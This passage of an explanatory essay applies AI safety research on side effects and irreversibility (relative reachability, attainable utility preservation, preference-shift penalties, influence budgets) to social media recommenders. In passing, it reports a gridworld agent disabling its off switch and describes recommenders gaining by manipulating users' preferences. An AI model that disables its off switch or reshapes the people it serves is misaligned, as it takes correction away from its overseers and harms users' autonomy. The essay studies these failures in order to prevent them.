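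The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it penalizes each change only once. This removes the agent's incentive to offset its earlier actions, but it can miss delayed effects, so the agent also has to predict how events would unfold after each choice. Agents trained using relative reachability with a stepwise baseline avoided the bad behavior in the sushi and vase worlds, and in another where the agent could push a box permanently into a corner.

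It isn't clear what doing nothing means for a feed. The app could show a chronological feed, random clips or a blank screen, and each would affect the viewer differently. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If a platform uses its existing feed as the baseline and that feed already keeps people up until 1 a.m., a new version that does the same incurs no penalty for it.

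The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which the researchers say is impractical beyond gridworlds. A user described by only 30 yes-or-no traits could be in any of about a billion states.

### Preserving the ability to reach other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty that needs no list of states. It uses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

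penalty = Σ |value achievable after the action − value achievable after doing nothing|

The agent's reward falls by β times this penalty, divided by the total value achievable after doing nothing. This method, called attainable utility preservation, works if the ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with the ability to achieve others, because protecting arbitrary goals then also protects the one the designers forgot to specify. In one gridworld, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner.

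The original penalty concerns what the agent can achieve. The example below applies it to what a viewer can achieve, using invented values for three goals.

| | Sleep by midnight | Finish a long book | See friends | Total change | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Late-night series | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Language course | 10 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 0.25 |

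The language course gets the same penalty as the series, although it only helps the viewer. Counting only losses would fix this, but Turner and colleagues also count gains because an agent that disables its off switch gains the ability to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. A recommender that made its users more predictable would likewise gain power over what they do. A platform could therefore count all changes in the recommender's abilities but only losses in the viewer's.

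Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds. The version that planned with a perfect model of its world passed all five tests, but a version that learned without one disabled its off switch. Recommenders don't have a perfect model of their users either. Relative reachability failed two of the tests, though Turner and colleagues think it would have passed if it had used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

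The weight β is also hard to set, because too low a value allows damage and too high a value stops the agent from doing its job. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. For a feed, this would work well only for outcomes that appear soon after the recommendation. If an effect takes six months to appear, the system will have made six months of recommendations before it can correct the weight.

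### Learning which changes are irreversible

A system could instead learn from data which changes tend not to reverse. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) train a function that gives higher values to states that tend to come later. Vases break but seldom become whole again, so states with broken vases get higher values. The agent receives a penalty whenever the value rises, and the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is about a hundred times the penalty for breaking one.

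What the function learns depends on whose actions produced the data. Rahaman and colleagues point out that if the data came from someone who repairs pottery, whole vases would appear to come after broken ones. They therefore use an agent that acts at random. A platform can't easily do the same, because its log reflects its own recommendations. If the app has been drawing people into fasting, fasting will look like a state that people naturally enter and never leave, even if a different feed could lead them out of it.

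*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a related method that trains a classifier to predict whether a change is more likely than its reverse. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes this approach for looking only a fixed number of steps ahead and using one threshold for every situation. Its own method instead keeps a running estimate for each action in each situation, and adds a way to roll the agent back after a mistake.

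*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) identifies a more basic problem. An object that has fallen out of a robot's reach lies still, so a recording of it looks the same forward and backward, and the classifier can't tell that the robot has lost it for good. The same problem arises with a viewer who has watched fasting clips every night for a year, because one night's log looks much like the next whether the viewer is content or unable to stop.

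To test whether a robot can recover, the researchers save the entire state of the simulation, try several ways back, and then restore the saved state. They used this test to label 44.9 million recorded steps and found that 28.3% were irreversible. Robots learning without anyone to reset the scene often got stuck, including those using safety methods. In one task, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the target moved toward the edge of the table. A platform can't save a copy of a viewer and try several treatments on it, so it has to rely on the kind of estimate that fails in these simulations.

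### Staying near safe shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* applies a penalty of this kind to recommenders. It specifies a few trusted preference shifts, called safe shifts, and penalizes the recommender for moving users far from them, rather than trying to define a bad shift.

In this method, engineers first train a model on past choices to predict how users' preferences develop. Before deploying a new recommender, they use the model to simulate how it would change those preferences. They then train the recommender on three equally weighted scores: engagement as judged by users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The paper calls the development of preferences under random recommendations "natural".

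The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences drifted toward whatever was easiest to satisfy. The table shows the results for recommenders that planned ahead.

| Preferences used to judge the content | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum of all three | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement, as judged by current preferences, by 30% and greatly raised the other two scores. The sum was expected to rise because the researchers trained the system to maximize it. The more useful finding is that a recommender trained only on the learned model of users, as a real one would have to be, did almost as well when the researchers checked it against the true simulated preferences, with a sum of 15.52. The learned model ranked this recommender and the one without a penalty correctly,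 but it made the latter look much safer than it was, scoring it at 7.17, more than twice its true score of 3.36.

A real platform can observe only users' choices, so the method infers their preferences by assuming a rule for how people choose, and the platform can't check the inferred preferences against the true ones. The inference still worked when the assumed rule was somewhat wrong, but the rule treats choices as evidence of what people want, which is a mistake when viewing is compulsive. The simulation was also designed to reward manipulation, so the results don't show how common manipulation is on real platforms.

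Random recommendations are also a strange model of how preferences develop naturally. The paper's ideal baseline would be the preferences of people who could see all content and choose freely, but no such people exist.

### A budget for influence

A budget caps influence instead of trading it against engagement, as a penalty does. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose two limits. Each week, the platform would measure the gap between the user's expected preferences under its recommender and under a baseline. No weekly gap could exceed δ, and the sum of the gaps could not exceed a budget B.

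The budget adds up the gap for as long as the gap remains, so lasting changes use more of the budget. Suppose tastes run from 0 to 10, the budget B is 10, and a week of recommendations shifts someone's taste by 0.5. If half of the shift carries over each week, it uses 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1 unit in total. If 99% carries over, it would eventually use 50 units, exceeding the budget in the 23rd week. A platform that checked for only 12 weeks would find that the lasting shift had used 5.7 units and approve it.

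Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap. A recommender could move someone all the way to the limit in one evening and then stop. Limiting how much the gap grows each week would be closer to their aim. The formula also compares expected preferences, so a feed that is equally likely to move a person three points left or right has an expected change of zero and stays within the limit.

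The paper does not specify the baseline, the limits or the measure of distance, and it contains no experiment. It acknowledges that a baseline without intervention fails when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction. If the fasting viewer would stay ill without the app's help, a feed that aids recovery departs from the baseline and uses up the budget. A platform could exempt recovery, but it would then have to decide what counts as recovery.

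### Whose preferences count

The result of each of these methods depends on whose judgment it uses, and a recommender can change that person's judgment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him one anyway, he rates it at −100 but becomes a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Three recommendations earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each moment will convert him.

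The paper compares eight objectives, each of which gives a different answer to whose evaluation should count.

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The self at each moment | The system gains by converting Bob |
| The final self | Nothing that earlier selves wanted counts |
| The initial self | Old preferences become locked in |
| The self that would have developed without the system | The system can't help anyone do better than that |
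| The self at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often only doing nothing is permitted |
| The self right now, with no planning ahead | Clickbait can still win |
| One self that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose |
| Every possible self, each of which must do at least as well as with inaction | Often only doing nothing is permitted |

Relying on the initial self can make someone miserable, even though it seems the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and it keeps encouraging him after he finds that he hates the life, because his initial self wanted it. If Bob had been a believer at the start, a system with the same objective would keep him a believer and draw him back whenever he began to doubt.

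Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no objective that is right in every case. They are still hopeful, because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. But a platform serves too many people to rely on the kind of judgment a friend uses, and it has a financial interest in which objective it chooses.

Critics can also object that all penalties on lasting influence are paternalistic. If a man came to love chess after watching a hundred recommended videos, his new interest would count as an unsafe shift, and a platform that had held those videos back would have overruled him without his knowledge. This is a good reason to let adults see and change the penalty setting, but a weaker reason to have no penalty, because a feed without one also influences people according to weights that the company chose.

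### Users who limit their own drift

One answer to the charge of paternalism is to let users limit the influence themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less when they notice that their opinions have moved. Whenever a user's opinion is further from the original than a set tolerance, the model divides their chance of clicking by a fixed number. If that number is 2, a user who always clicked will click about 3% of the time after five such occasions.

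In a simplified case without friends, suppose the original opinion is 0, the platform always recommends content at 1, and each click gives

new opinion = 0.3 × original + 0.2 × current + 0.5 × recommended

The opinion of a user who always clicks settles at 0.625. After the user stops clicking, each step keeps 40% of the current opinion, so it falls to 0.25, 0.10 and then 0.04. The paper proves that if the recommendations and friends' opinions are far enough from the user's original opinion, the chance of clicking tends to zero, and the feed then affects the user only through friends who still follow it.

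This success depends on the assumption that users' opinions return to what they were once they stop clicking. The model has no irreversible effects, so it can't show whether users could protect themselves from them. Success also requires users to remember their earlier opinions and still want to hold them. In the payment experiment on phone use, participants knew that the apps were habit-forming but hardly changed their behavior in advance. The chance of clicking also never rises again in this model, so a user with a persistent recommender ends up abandoning it, including the parts they liked.

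### Hard limits, staged release and delays

None of the papers that propose these penalties and budgets tests its method on a live platform. Platforms do use some simpler rules, which don't require a model of how users change.

A penalty lowers an item's score, but a sufficiently engaging item can still rank highly. For example, a clip with a predicted engagement of 3.0 and a penalty of 2.0 scores 1.0, which still places it above item B at 0.9. For the gravest effects, such as a child's death, a hard limit is better because it excludes an item whatever its score. X's code already contains such filters. Chee and colleagues assume that filtering works perfectly.

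Filters make mistakes, and when dangerous clips are rare, most of the clips a filter removes can be harmless. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million clips show a deadly challenge, and a filter catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It removes 950 dangerous clips and about 100,000 harmless ones, and it misses 50 dangerous clips. Human reviewers can restore many of the harmless clips. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that fixed limits are too rigid as a general rule, since a cook who may never do anything irreversible can't break an egg. Hard limits therefore suit a short list of effects that a platform can define in advance.

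Demotion is a milder penalty. Facebook's test on borderline videos showed that it can reduce how much of this material real users see without reducing their engagement.

A staged release extends the small trial described earlier by showing a new feature to larger and larger groups, as long as no harm appears. Platforms already try most changes on a sample of users, but mainly to measure engagement, and often too briefly to catch slow harms. Each stage also has to include enough people to reveal rare harms. If 30,000 people use a feature and none suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be about 1 in 10,000, which would mean 10,000 injuries among 100 million users. To detect an increase in an illness that also occurs without the feature, the platform would need an even larger group and a comparison group.

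A cooling-off period delays the effect of an impulse. For example, an app could wait three days before recommending another fasting clip. If each viewing adds one unit to an effect that halves every four days, daily viewing builds up to 6.3 units, and viewing every third day to 2.5. If the effect never fades, the viewer reaches the same total later, unless they lose interest in the meantime. The limit tool that people used on real phones in the payment experiment also relied on delays, but the experiment didn't test the delays separately from the limits.

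Paternalism is a weaker objection to stricter defaults for minors, since adults already make many choices for children. Such defaults also suit the uncertainty about adolescent habits, because a default that proves too strict is easy to relax later. Meta's August 2026 settlement includes two such defaults, a time limit and an overnight block. Both apply to every teenager's account at once, so researchers will have no comparison group of teenagers using the same apps without them unless Meta introduces the changes in stages.
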